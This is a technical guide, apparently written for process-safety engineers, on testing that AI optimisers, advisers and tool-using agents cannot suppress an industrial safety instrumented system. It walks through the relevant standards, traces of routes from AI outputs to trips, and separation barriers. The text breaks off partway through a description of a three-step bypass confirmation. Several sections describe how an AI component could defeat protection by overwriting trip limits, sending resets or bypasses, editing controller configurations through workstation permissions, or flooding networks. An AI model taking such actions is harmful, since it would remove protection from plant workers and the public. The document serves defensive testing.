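# Testing that an AI output cannot suppress a safety instrumented system

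## Safety instrumented systems and where AI connects to them

A safety instrumented system (SIS) automatically brings an industrial process to a safe state when a measured quantity passes a dangerous limit. It consists of sensors, a safety controller and final elements such as valves or breakers. Reactors, boilers, compressors and oil wells commonly have one. A separate control system runs the plant from minute to minute, and the SIS normally does nothing noticeable.

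Companies now connect AI components to both systems. An AI component here is any learned model or AI agent whose output can reach the plant, the SIS or the people who run them. It can affect the protection without being part of it, for instance by overwriting a limit or leading an operator to switch off a sensor. Testers therefore try to establish non-interference, which means that no failure outside a safety function can cause that function to fail.

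### From the sensor to the valve

An SIS performs one or more safety functions, called safety instrumented functions in the standards. Each is a single protective task, such as closing a reactor's feed valve on high temperature. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) uses a pressure vessel to show the parts involved. Two instruments measure the pressure, a programmable safety controller applies an if-then rule to the readings, and a shutdown valve acts on the result.

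The sensor turns a temperature or pressure into an electrical signal. The safety controller (the logic solver, in the standards) compares that signal with a fixed limit, often after a two-out-of-three vote among sensors, so that one broken instrument can neither block the shutdown nor cause one. Once the reading passes the limit, the controller switches its output, which shuts a valve or opens a breaker (the final element). If the valve sticks, the protection fails even when the controller works perfectly.

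The control system (the basic process control system) has similar parts to an SIS but a different job. It continuously adjusts valves and heaters to hold the process at a chosen value, the setpoint. Its faults tend to show quickly, because the temperature drifts and an operator notices. A safety function may go years without being needed, and a fault in it can stay hidden until a test or a real emergency reveals it. An SIS therefore needs deliberate testing, and a year of smooth running with an AI component attached is almost no evidence that the protection still works.

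### Demands, trips, bypasses and resets

A demand is a condition that requires the safety function to act, and a trip is that action. An interlock is logic that forbids or forces an action when a condition holds. For example, an interlock can prevent a burner from lighting until the air fan runs. A trip is one kind of interlock by this definition, though many engineers use "interlock" only for logic that permits an action once a condition is met, as in the burner example.

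Plants also need legitimate ways to suspend the protection. A bypass deliberately disables a sensor or a whole safety function for a limited time, usually so that a technician can calibrate or replace something without a shutdown. A reset is a command that lets equipment restart after a trip. Until someone sends it, the valve stays shut even if the temperature has fallen. Any person or system that can set a bypass or send a reset can remove the protection without breaking any part of it, so if an AI component has write access, these two commands deserve at least as much attention as the model's stranger failures.

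Most trips act on loss of power. While the process is healthy, the safety controller feeds current to a small solenoid valve, which lets compressed air through to hold the shutdown valve open against a spring. To trip, the controller cuts the current, the air vents and the spring closes the valve. A cut cable, a blown fuse or a lost air supply has the same effect, so the most common breakdowns also cause a shutdown. Some functions, such as a fire deluge, need power to act, because a needless release does harm. The plant therefore has to monitor their power supply.

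Acting on loss of power protects against only some AI failures. An AI component that crashes sends no signal, and the absence of a signal cannot by itself keep a solenoid energised. The dangerous output is one that appears normal, such as a plausible low temperature or a repeated old value, because the circuit stays powered and the spring does not act.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

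The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that a safety function fails to act when needed. Safety integrity levels (SIL) divide this probability into four bands, and engineers assign each function a level based on a hazard and risk analysis.

| Level | PFD | Average number of demands per missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
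| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply where demands occur no more than about once a year. For functions used more often, as on many machines, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives the rate of unprotected events. With one demand every ten years and a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, an unprotected event would occur on average once every 2,000 years.

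PFD calculations mostly cover random hardware failures. They don't account well for systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design error or a wrong procedure and stop only when someone changes that cause. A data path that lets an AI component overwrite a trip limit is a systematic fault. A safety function can have a low calculated PFD and still fail every time the overwrite happens, so its SIL doesn't show that the AI component can't interfere with it.

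### The standards, and what they contain on AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Myklebust and colleagues assign it to product development. Process plants follow IEC 61511, and machine builders use IEC 62061 or ISO 13849. ISO 13849 has its own scale of performance levels, from a to e. The main part of the IEC 61511 set sold by IEC (2026) dates from 2016 and has a 2017 amendment. IEC (2026) published edition 2.2 of IEC 62061 in March.

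For a long time, there was very little guidance on AI in functional safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, was the two bodies' first attempt to fill that gap across industries. Its text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report covers AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one. It also covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, which is the usual arrangement when an optimiser controls a process and an SIS provides the protection.

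TR 5469 offers an example scheme that sorts AI by its closeness to the safety function:

- Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside the safety-related system. At A1 it can make automated decisions; at A2 it cannot, and does something like diagnostics.
- Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only while they develop the system, again with and without automated decision-making in the function.
- Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
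- Level D is for AI with no impact on the safety function, "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

The technology is graded separately, in three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I software under the existing standards. Class II also needs extra verification methods, because those standards cover only part of what it requires. For class III, nobody knew of methods that would reduce the risk enough when the report came out. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the C++ libraries under a neural network may qualify as class I, while the deep learning model itself more likely falls into class II or III.

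The scheme in the Bureau of Indian Standards text has no known route to acceptance for a class III model at any level from A1 to C. At level D, where the model is isolated, the ordinary concepts of risk reduction apply to all three classes, and the model may keep learning in service, which the scheme excludes at every other level. A plant owner with a large neural network therefore has a strong incentive to claim level D, so an assessor has good reason to ask for proof, much of which comes from non-interference testing.

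TR 5469 is informative, so it describes and suggests but sets no requirements. It also sketches architectures for AI inside a trip decision. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 will hold the requirements, for use alongside the functional safety standards, according to DIN's German project notice, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 gives guidance, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for that part describes a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees. Part 3 collects examples of application. It was still a committee draft in spring 2026, so its wording can still change. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, gives 11 April 2026 as the close of the voting and comment period. Anyone who wants to cite Part 1 or Part 2 in a contract should check its current stage first.

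The progress of TS 22440 matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on it. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I software, but includes class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. It does not include class III software, although the SIL concept may still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft also requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions but leaves security measures to the IEC 62443 series, so a tester concerned with manipulated AI outputs will need both IEC 61508 and IEC 62443.

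Voting on Part 1 of this third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The 2010 edition applies for now, but a project that starts today may well finish under different rules.

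### Where AI meets the plant

In October 2024, Myklebust and colleagues saw AI around an SIS mainly as an assistant to engineers. It could check a new hazard analysis against past ones, help classify equipment failures, or turn safety requirements into machine-readable form. They expected AI within a safety function only "in rare cases". Machine safety seems to be moving faster. In *Autonomy Demands Safety*, Stackpole (2026) describes how AI is driving changes in safety systems to cope with closer and less predictable contact between people and machines.

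For the tester, the uses of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in where their output lands.

An advisory model reads plant data and recommends an action, and an operator decides whether to carry it out. The model has no direct connection to the SIS, but if it wrongly attributes a high temperature reading to a faulty instrument and the operator bypasses that instrument, the advice has disabled the protection just as a direct command would have.

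An optimiser that writes setpoints acts on the control system, typically to save energy or raise output. Even if it is perfectly isolated from the SIS, it can change the risk, because the most profitable operating point is often close to a limit. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the rate of demands on a safety system, as this optimiser can. Suppose it raises demands from one in ten years to one a year. With the earlier PFD of 0.005, unprotected events go from one in 2,000 years to one in 200, a tenfold increase in risk without any interference with the SIS. Interlock tests will not reveal this increase, so the hazard analysis has to deal with the demand rate separately.

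It is harder to determine where AI agents connect to a safety instrumented system. These are mostly language models that call software tools, for example to search manuals, write work orders or edit configuration files. An engineer can list the few outputs of a setpoint optimiser, but an agent can produce whatever its accounts and tools permit. Its permissions are therefore a better guide to what it can reach than its intended task. For example, an account on an engineering workstation may permit changes to a trip limit even if nobody meant the agent to make them.

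Learned sensors estimate a quantity that no instrument measures directly, such as a concentration inferred from temperatures and flows, or the presence of a person in a camera image. An estimate shown on an operator's screen is advice, but if the estimate feeds the trip decision, the model is part of the safety function, at level A1. The task is then to show that the function tolerates the model's errors, rather than to keep the AI out.

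### The example reactor

The following reactor is an illustration. It is invented, and so are its numbers.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Normal operating temperature | 180 °C |
| Trip limit | 210 °C |
| Harm unavoidable from | 235 °C |
| Worst heating rate | 0.5 °C per second |
| Time available | 50 s |
| Sensor response | 5 s |
| Safety controller response | 0.5 s |
| Valve closing time | 12 s |
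| Total trip time | 17.5 s |

The time available runs from when the temperature reaches the trip limit until it is too late to prevent the harm. Here it is (235 − 210) / 0.5 = 50 s. Process safety time, a related term in IEC 61511, starts earlier, at the failure that sets off the event, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

The high-temperature function closes the feed valve. Its three delays add up to 17.5 s, which leaves 32.5 s to spare. If heating continues at the worst rate until the valve has closed and then stops, the temperature peaks at 218.75 °C. Real reactors have more inertia than this assumes, and a real calculation would include it.

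A second safety function trips the reactor on low coolant flow. The AI component is an optimiser whose only intended output is setpoints, which it writes through the control system. The control system then adjusts the process as usual.

### Suppression and needless trips

Suppression means that a demand arises and the trip either never happens or happens too late. In the example reactor, an added delay of more than 32.5 s is as bad as no trip. If an AI output moved the trip limit from 210 °C to 230 °C, the function would still fire and the event log would still show a closed valve, but only 10 s would be available for a trip that needs 17.5 s. With any limit above the break-even point of 226.25 °C, the valve closes after harm has become unavoidable, so a test that checks only whether the valve closed would pass a function that cannot prevent the harm.

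A needless trip is the opposite of suppression, because the function acts when no demand exists. It interrupts production and sometimes spoils a batch, and restarting a plant is itself hazardous. It can also lead to suppression, since operators who have had five false shutdowns in a month will be tempted to bypass the sensor that caused them. The remedies for the two faults often conflict. Designing the system to trip whenever a signal looks doubtful protects against suppression but causes more needless trips.

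An AI component can also cause a trip that is necessary. If the optimiser in the example outputs a setpoint of 215 °C and the control system applies it, the temperature actually rises above 210 °C and the SIS shuts the reactor down. The owner loses a batch because of the bad setpoint, but the safety function has worked, so an interlock test should record the run as a pass and log the setpoint separately as an optimiser fault.

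## Tracing every route from an AI output to the safety function

An AI output can pass through several devices before it affects a safety function, so testers trace its whole path before they choose any tests. They list every output of the AI component and follow each one until nothing further depends on it. At every step they ask whether a wrong, late or missing value could prevent a trip, delay it, or weaken it so that it happens but gives less protection or none.

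### Following an output to its last consumer

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, advises plant owners to inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them. Engineers easily forget the components that merely rely on the AI. For example, a batch scheduling program may read a database of past setpoints. If an AI optimiser now chooses those setpoints, the scheduler depends on it.

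The table traces the setpoints of the example reactor's optimiser. The database and the scheduler are additions for this illustration.

| Receiver | What it receives | What it passes on | Possible effect on a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | Setpoints | Feed valve position | None by itself |
| Feed valve | Position command | Feed flow | Delay, if the SIS closes the same valve |
| Reactor | Feed flow | Heating rate | Weakening, if less time is available |
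| History database | Record of setpoints | Data for the scheduler | None by itself |
| Batch scheduler | Past data | Batch step | Stop, if a step suspends the trip |

A tester who stopped at the control system or the database would have found nothing wrong. All three possible effects occur further along.

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that risk depends less on an AI's capability than on its authority. He asks what the AI can change, under which conditions, and how short the path is from its decision to a physical consequence. For a language-model agent, the list of outputs therefore comes from its permissions. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. A tester can then compare the traced routes with what the AI component has written.

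### What each analysis method finds and misses

Most plants already have a list of the signals between instruments and controllers, with the source, destination and range of each. This list is a good place to start, and the tester can add a column for the programs that can write each value. But it contains only the connections that somebody designed and recorded. It probably won't include a remote desktop session that a vendor set up during commissioning, and it won't include the effect of feed flow on temperature, because that isn't a signal.

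A cause-and-effect matrix describes the trip logic. Its rows are causes, such as high temperature, and its columns are effects, such as closing the feed valve. A mark in a cell means the cause must trigger the effect. For each mark, the tester lists everything the action relies on, including the sensors and their voting, the trip limit, any bypass, the reset, and any plant mode that suspends the function. Any path from an AI output to one of these is a route. The matrix usually omits timing. The same mark can stand for a valve that closes in 12 s or one that takes 40 s, so a tester who relies on the matrix alone will miss delays.

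Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the individual parts. The analyst assumes that one signal is too high, too low, frozen, late or missing, and works out the consequences. This covers single faults in an AI output well. FMEA is weaker on combinations of faults because it considers only one cause at a time, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. For example, a bad setpoint or a forgotten bypass may do no harm alone, but together they can overheat a reactor with nothing to stop it.

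System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis based on control actions, meaning the commands that people and machines give. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback. They look for commands that could be unsafe and work out how each could come about. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody gives it when the process needs it.
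- Somebody gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

The example optimiser's command "raise the temperature setpoint" is unsafe while coolant flow is low, or if the optimiser repeats it before the reactor has responded to the last increase. Every component may be working correctly in both cases, so a search for broken parts can miss these hazards.

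In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026), who developed STPA, compares it with HAZOP, the team review of process deviations that most chemical plants use. She reports that two expert teams analysed the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertiliser plant without knowing about an incident there. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to cut off a seal gas valve during a trip, and that gap contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident with less than half the people and in less than half the time. HAZOP also gave too little attention to automatic mode changes, conflicting commands from several controllers and shared causes that defeat redundancy, all of which an AI component can introduce.

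This was only one plant, and the account comes from the method's developer. Sulaman and colleagues got a more even result when they compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system. Both methods found 13 hazards, STPA alone found another 9, and FMEA alone another 8. The numbers are too small to rank the methods, but they are a good reason to use both. STPA has no step for ranking hazards by severity, and it can easily miss an AI component that nobody has put in the diagram.

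Testers can pick out the worst combinations with a check from security work. For each accident scenario in a plant's hazard analysis, the safety consultancy Kenexis asks whether an attacker could both cause the upset and defeat every safeguard against it, for instance by changing an alarm setting and bypassing a safety function. Testers can ask the same about an AI component. If one safeguard is a spring-loaded relief valve, the answer is no, because a network command can't hold that valve shut.

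### Tracing faults back through the safety program

These methods work only if somebody knows what the safety controller does with its inputs, and its program may contain thousands of function blocks. Failure mode reasoning uses the program to work out how faulty inputs lead to a dangerous output. In *Reasoning with failures*, Jahanian and McIver (2020) start from a dangerous output, such as no trip when there should be one, and work backwards block by block until only the program's inputs remain. They need to know only whether each value is too high, too low or correct, not the value itself.

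Their simplest example has two pressure sensors and two possible programs. The first program trips if the average of the readings is above the limit, so it can miss a trip if sensor 1 *or* sensor 2 reads too low. The second trips if either reading is above the limit, so it misses a trip only if sensor 1 *and* sensor 2 both read too low. The programs behave alike while both sensors work correctly, but only the second tolerates a low reading from one of them.

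Suppose the example reactor has two temperature sensors and one is frozen at 180 °C. If the program averages the readings, the average reaches the 210 °C limit only when the healthy sensor reads 240 °C, 5 °C beyond the point where harm becomes unavoidable. If the program compares each reading with the limit separately, the healthy sensor causes the trip at 210 °C. An AI output that can freeze a single reading is therefore a route to suppression if the program averages.

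Jahanian and McIver also describe a system that protects a gas-fired boiler against high water level. Its program has more than 2,170 function blocks and nearly 100 inputs, and performs 34 safety functions. The analysis produced 39 failure scenarios, covering both missed and needless trips. It took less than an hour once the failure data were available, while a similar analysis by hand would take days. A tester can look up each dangerous input from such scenarios in the signal list and check whether an AI component lies upstream.

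The method assumes the program itself is correct. It does not yet handle timing, so it can't find a late trip. It also treats the trip limit as a fixed part of the comparison block. If an AI component might overwrite the limit, the analyst has to model the limit as another input, or the analysis will miss that route.

### Routes through equipment, networks and people

The most obvious route is a direct write to the safety controller, which could change a trip limit, set a bypass, send a reset or alter the program. Koelemij would not let AI or optimisation systems change trip settings or shutdown logic, or bypass independent safeguards. The trace still has to check for this access because it can be indirect. In some plants the control system may pass resets to the SIS, in which case an optimiser that can write to any value in the control system can send one.

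Plant mode is easier to overlook. A pump could never start if a low-flow trip were always active, so the safety controller may suspend this trip for a while during start-up. A batch reactor may need different temperature limits in different steps. If the control system sends the current step to the SIS, an incorrect value can suspend a trip or select the wrong limit. The SIS then works as its designers specified, and its records show no bypass. An AI component is on this route even if it only decides when the next step begins.

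Some plants use the same sensor or valve for control and protection. If an AI component can change the range of a shared sensor, both systems will receive the same wrong reading. With a shared valve, the control system may be commanding it to open when the SIS has to close it, and the trip must override that command. Kenexis uses a rule of thumb that a valve moves about one inch per second, so a valve that used to be half open will take longer to close if an optimiser keeps it fully open. Requirements should therefore specify the closing time from fully open.

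A shared network can delay a trip if sensor readings or trip commands travel over it and the AI component floods it with traffic. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a hypothetical example with a measurable limit, in which a maintenance model's data collection must not exceed 80% of network bandwidth. Engineering stations are a more serious concern, because the software on them can reprogram the safety controller. An AI assistant on such a station can affect the SIS without its own connection to it, by editing a configuration file that an engineer may then trust and load into the controller.

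Alarms and advice act through people. An operator often responds to an alarm and corrects the problem before the SIS has to act. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) gives 0.1 as the typical probability that this response fails. Kenexis explains that IEC 61511 does not let analysts assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Together, these figures imply a demand on the SIS about once in 110 years. If an AI tool hides the alarm or ranks it below fifty trivial ones, the operator's response is lost and the demand rate returns to once in 11 years. Even that may be optimistic, because the 11-year figure is for conventional control and a learned optimiser needs its own evidence.

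The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant, which involved no AI, shows how much operators depend on the information they get. As Leveson recounts, operators were warming up a reactor and thought it was starting too slowly. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and they added heat when the reactor was already too hot. An AI adviser that omitted the rate of rise, or called it normal, could mislead operators in the same way. The automatic protection worked as designed, but it closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which prevented the reactor from venting.

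### When the process becomes faster than its protection

A safety function that works as designed can still be too slow if the process has changed since the function was designed. Suppose the optimiser learns to run the example reactor with more feed and a more concentrated mixture, while keeping every setpoint within the permitted range. If the cooling then fails, the temperature rises at 1.0 °C per second instead of 0.5 °C per second, and the time available is (235 − 210) / 1.0 = 25 s.

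| | At 0.5 °C per second | At 1.0 °C per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 50 s | 25 s |
| Total trip time | 17.5 s | 17.5 s |
| Time to spare | 32.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Share of the time available used | 35% | 70% |
| Peak temperature | 218.75 °C | 227.5 °C |

The trip still prevents the harm, but it no longer meets a common design rule that a safety function should use at most half the available time, or 12.5 s here. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) calls this a rule of thumb and measures the time from the trip point, not from the failure that started the event.

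The high-temperature function can't use the time before the temperature reaches its trip limit. Including that time, as process safety time does by starting at the initial failure, would change the result. If the reactor starts heating from 180 °C as soon as the cooling fails, it takes 30 s to reach the trip limit and another 25 s to reach 235 °C. Half of those 55 s is 27.5 s, so a 17.5 s trip would seem to comply.

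This confusion is one reason the IEC 61511 committee planned in January 2025 to base the response requirement on a new term, maximum equipment response time. According to Kenexis, whose president is on the committee, this time is measured from when the sensor itself reaches the trip point. The example's 5 s sensor delay would then be subtracted from both figures, leaving 12.5 s of action in 20 s, or 62.5%, which is still more than half. Many modern projects find the time available by dynamic simulation instead of assuming a constant heating rate, according to PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025).

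Engineers disagree about whether the half rule is necessary. Kenexis rejects it and requires only that the function be faster than the time available. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary but explains that valves stick and sensors foul, so a trip becomes slower over the years, and the margin is the amount of slowing the plant can tolerate. Where fouling is likely and no better data exist, he suggests assuming that response times grow by 7% a year, compounded. At that rate, the example's trip would take about 15 years to slow from 17.5 s to 50 s, but only about 5 years to slow to 25 s. The optimiser has therefore used up most of the allowance for wear, although breaking the half rule doesn't make the reactor unsafe today.

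With these numbers, the reactor meets the half rule as long as its temperature rises no faster than about 0.71 °C per second. Above about 1.43 °C per second, the trip comes too late. The optimiser can push the reactor past either threshold without sending anything to the SIS. A network scan would find no connection between the optimiser and the SIS, and a technician who simulated a high temperature and timed the valve would still measure a normal trip time.

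### Requirements that a test can fail

A testable requirement includes a signal, a condition and a time limit. A tester can't use "the AI shall not interfere with the SIS" because it leaves out what to measure and when the result counts as a failure. The following examples are for the illustrative reactor, assuming that the SIS closes a feed valve that the control system also uses.

| Route | Condition | Signal | Requirement |
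|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write of a limit | The temperature passes 210 °C while the optimiser's account tries to set a trip limit of 230 °C | Feed valve position | Shut within 17.5 s |
| Direct write of a reset | Resets arrive every second after a trip, with the temperature still above 210 °C | Feed valve position | Stays shut for the full 10 minutes of the test |
| Plant mode | The temperature passes 210 °C while the batch step is wrong, frozen or missing | Feed valve position | Shut within 17.5 s |
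| Shared valve | The control system commands the valve fully open during a trip | Feed valve position | Shut within 12 s of the trip command |
| Shared network | The AI component sends as much traffic as its connection permits | Safety controller output | Switches within 0.5 s of the input passing the limit |
| Alarms and advice | The AI adviser reports a normal temperature while the real one rises | SIS temperature on the operator's screen | Correct and no more than 2 s old |
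| State of the process | Cooling fails after any combination of setpoints that the optimiser can write | Heating rate from 210 °C upwards | At most 0.7 °C per second over any 5 s |

The 0.7 °C per second in the last row comes from the half rule, rounded down. A fixed cap on feed rate might be one way to meet it. The test should run on a process simulation, because cutting the cooling to a full reactor would be unsafe.

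The limit of 17.5 s is the healthy trip time. If the tester allowed the whole 50 s instead, an AI component could add 32 s of delay and still pass. Similarly, when discussing wear, Dearden says engineers should replace any slower design figures with the times they measured when the function was new and healthy. A real requirement also needs a small tolerance for measurement error.

The tester also has to measure the response time from the right point. The 17.5 s limit starts when the reactor passes 210 °C and includes 5 s for the sensor to respond. If the tester feeds an artificial signal straight into the safety controller, the test bypasses the sensor and the limit becomes 12.5 s. If the tester kept the 17.5 s limit, the system could pass while responding up to 5 s too late.

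Kenexis normally divides a 10 s response into 1 s for the sensor, 1 s for the safety controller and 8 s for the valve, mainly so that each supplier knows what to deliver. Separate limits are also useful in a non-interference test, because with only a total limit, a fast valve could make up for a controller that AI traffic has slowed down.

Routes that engineers believe are closed also need a requirement. Engineers may believe that the optimiser's account cannot change a trip limit, but somebody may have widened its permissions since the last review. Testing this with an attempted write takes only a few minutes.

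## Separating the AI from the safety controller and its bypasses

After testers trace the routes from an AI output to a safety function, engineers have to close each route or limit what can pass along it. IEC 61511 sets the minimum requirements for process plants. Its separation clauses cover the control system and other equipment around the SIS, so they also apply to an AI component that works through that equipment.

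### What IEC 61511 requires

Clause 11.2.2 deals with equipment inside the SIS that isn't part of any safety function. If such hardware or software can harm a safety function, in normal operation or after a fault, designers must treat it as part of the SIS and build it to the highest SIL among the functions it can harm. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* gives the example of switches that show whether a shutoff valve has moved. Engineers often wire them to the safety controller, which raises an alarm if the valve is in the wrong position. The trip doesn't need this alarm, so designers keep the alarm's wiring and logic separate to avoid interfering with the trip.

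A learned model that checked valve movements in the same controller would come under this clause. If it could affect a SIL 2 trip, it would have to meet SIL 2 itself, and there may be no accepted way for a large neural network to do that. The practical solution is to remove the model's ability to affect the trip.

The first edition of the standard, now withdrawn, defined adequate independence more helpfully in a note (IEC, 2003). It required that neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to their software can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. The condition on programming access matters most for an agent that edits code. The same edition allowed an ordinary industrial controller for a SIL 2 function only if an assessment showed, among many other things, that the controller did not use AI.

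Clause 11.2.4 requires designers to keep the SIS separate from the control system only if the owner doesn't intend to qualify the control system under IEC 61511 as well, and only as far as the SIS needs to keep its safety integrity. Few owners would want to qualify the control system, because every setpoint change would then need formal approval, as Kenexis points out. An optimiser that wrote one setpoint a minute would need 1,440 approvals a day.

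Two notes to the clause allow the SIS and the control system to exchange operating information, and to share devices if someone demonstrates that a control system failure doesn't compromise the safety functions. A plant can therefore connect an AI component to its control system and still comply, but the owner has to produce that demonstration.

Clause 11.2.9 of IEC 61511 requires designers to consider every dependency between the SIS, the control system and other protection layers. Clause 11.2.10 covers a particularly dangerous case, in which the failure of a shared device could both create a demand on the SIS and stop it from responding. Designers may share such a device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, and Kenexis expects that analysis to include a quantitative fault tree.

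Suppose the example reactor has only one feed valve, which sticks fully open once in 100 years, and the extra feed overheats the reactor. The safety function needs the same valve and can't respond, so harm follows once in 100 years, however good the sensors and the safety controller are. With a separate safety valve, the stuck control valve only places a demand on the safety function, and at a PFD of 0.005 this cause would lead to an unprotected event once in 20,000 years. An optimiser that moves the shared valve more often than operators did will also wear it out sooner, so an analysis that predates the optimiser may no longer hold.

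### Data going into and out of the SIS

Clause 11.7 covers operator stations, engineering stations and data links. These are the requirements that matter most for an AI component:

| Clause | Requirement | Consequence for an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7.2.3 | Key locks, passwords or similar means prevent unauthorised bypasses | Its accounts must not have bypass rights |
| 11.7.2.5 | Nobody can change the SIS program from an operator station | It must not be able to change a trip limit there |
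| 11.7.2.6 | Equipment or procedures confirm that data from the control system arrived correctly | A corrupted batch step must not take effect |
| 11.7.2.7 | Wrong data from the control system does not compromise safety | Neither must a false batch step that arrives intact |
| 11.7.3.1 | A failure of the engineering station does not affect any safety function | An assistant on that station needs the same scrutiny |
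| 11.7.4.1 | A failed data link does not stop the SIS from reaching or holding a safe state | Silence or excess traffic must not delay a trip |

Clauses 11.7.2.6 and 11.7.2.7 are easy to confuse. Error checking on a data link can satisfy 11.7.2.6 because it detects a value that changed in transit, but it does not detect a value that was already wrong when the AI component sent it.

A plant can also make the opposite mistake of letting the SIS depend on an outside connection. Kenexis describes an oil company that had to stop a pump when a tank half a kilometre away became too full. It had no cable between the two sites, so the high-level alarm triggered a telephone call, and the call triggered the shutdown. If a safety function needs an outside signal, the SIS has to detect the loss of that signal and trip in time to prevent the hazard. An AI service is a poor source for such a signal because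 its response time can vary and its supplier may take it offline.

Clause 15.2.4 of IEC 61511 also provides a formal basis for these tests. It requires SIS validation to confirm that adverse interactions with the control system and other connected systems don't affect the SIS, and that the SIS communicates properly even during a data overload.

### Comparing the barriers

Engineers have several ways to put these requirements into practice:

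| Barrier | What it stops | What it costs | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | All network writes to the SIS | Separate displays, and switches for bypass and reset | Laptops, shared devices, process changes, advice |
| One-way data transfer out of the SIS | All writes over that link | Another way to bypass and reset | Other links, old data on screens |
| Gateway with a list of permitted writes | Writes that are not on the list | Upkeep of the list | Harmful values in permitted writes, overload, restart |
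| Fixed limits on setpoints | Setpoints outside the range | Some production | Combinations of permitted setpoints |
| Separate valves | Conflicting commands to a shared valve | A second valve and its maintenance | Closing time at full flow, shared air supply |

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) calls complete isolation of control and safety systems a legacy concept and describes three more closely connected arrangements. In an interfaced design, a simple data link joins the two systems. An integrated design puts them on a common network, sometimes with one engineering station for both. In a common design, control and safety functions run in the same controller. The Association found integrated designs increasingly prevalent and common ones still rare. It warns that cybersecurity risk increases with integration and that independence is harder to demonstrate in a common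 design. Products of all these kinds have third-party certificates, but a certificate doesn't cover an AI component that the owner connects later.

Isolation also has a drawback specific to optimisers. If the SIS closes the safety valve on the example reactor's feed line and the optimiser receives no trip signal, its data show only that the feed has stopped. It may then raise the feed setpoint until the control valve is wide open, causing a surge of feed into the reactor when the operator resets the trip.

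One-way transfer avoids this problem because the optimiser can still read the SIS status. The usual device is a data diode, which sends light through a fibre that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No message can travel back, whatever software an attacker or agent controls. The receiver also can't request a lost message, so a frozen value may stay on the operator's screen. Each value therefore needs a time stamp and an alarm that sounds when the value is too old. In a batch plant, a diode would also keep the current batch step from reaching the SIS.

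A gateway can let in selected messages using a list of permitted messages. The list can specify the variable, the allowed values and the sender, but the sender's identity is often misleading. Bypass requests normally reach the SIS from the control system. If an AI component can place a request in the control system, a gateway between that system and the SIS will pass it on as if an operator had made it. The plant therefore needs a second list between the AI component and the control system. For the example reactor's optimiser, that list would contain only setpoints.

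Setpoint limits belong in the control system, because a faulty optimiser could bypass limits in its own software. Limits in the control system would have blocked the 215 °C setpoint that caused a necessary trip in the example. However, limits on individual setpoints can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the reactor's worst heating rate is proportional to feed rate times concentration, and the limits allow the optimiser to raise each by 30%. The worst heating rate could then increase by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69, from 0.5 °C to 0.845 °C per second, which exceeds the required maximum of 0.7 °C per second. Limiting each increase to 18% would keep the rate just below 0.7 °C per second. A limit on the product of the two would be less restrictive, because it would still allow 40% more feed at the original concentration.

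A risk analysis can't credit a protection layer in the control system, such as this limit, with more than a tenfold risk reduction unless the owner designs and manages that system under IEC 61511. The layer must also be independent of whatever started the event. A limit in the controller that receives the optimiser's setpoints is independent of the optimiser, but not of a failure in that controller.

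For the example reactor, the best combination is probably a one-way link, a separate safety valve on the feed, and limits in the control system on individual setpoints and their combined effect. The optimiser needs to read from the SIS but does not need to write to it. The plant still has a legitimate need for bypasses and resets.

### The three-step confirmation

Operators generally prefer to set a bypass from the screen they already use, so the control system has to send a command to the SIS. The simplest design copies a bit from the control system's memory to the SIS's. Kenexis warns that cosmic radiation can flip such a bit. A good safety controller checks its own memory on every cycle and corrects such errors, but an ordinary control system doesn't. The data link would then copy the wrong bit to the SIS, turning off the safety function without anyone having requested a bypass.

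The modern remedy is an exchange of three messages:

1. The control system sends a request to bypass a particular sensor.
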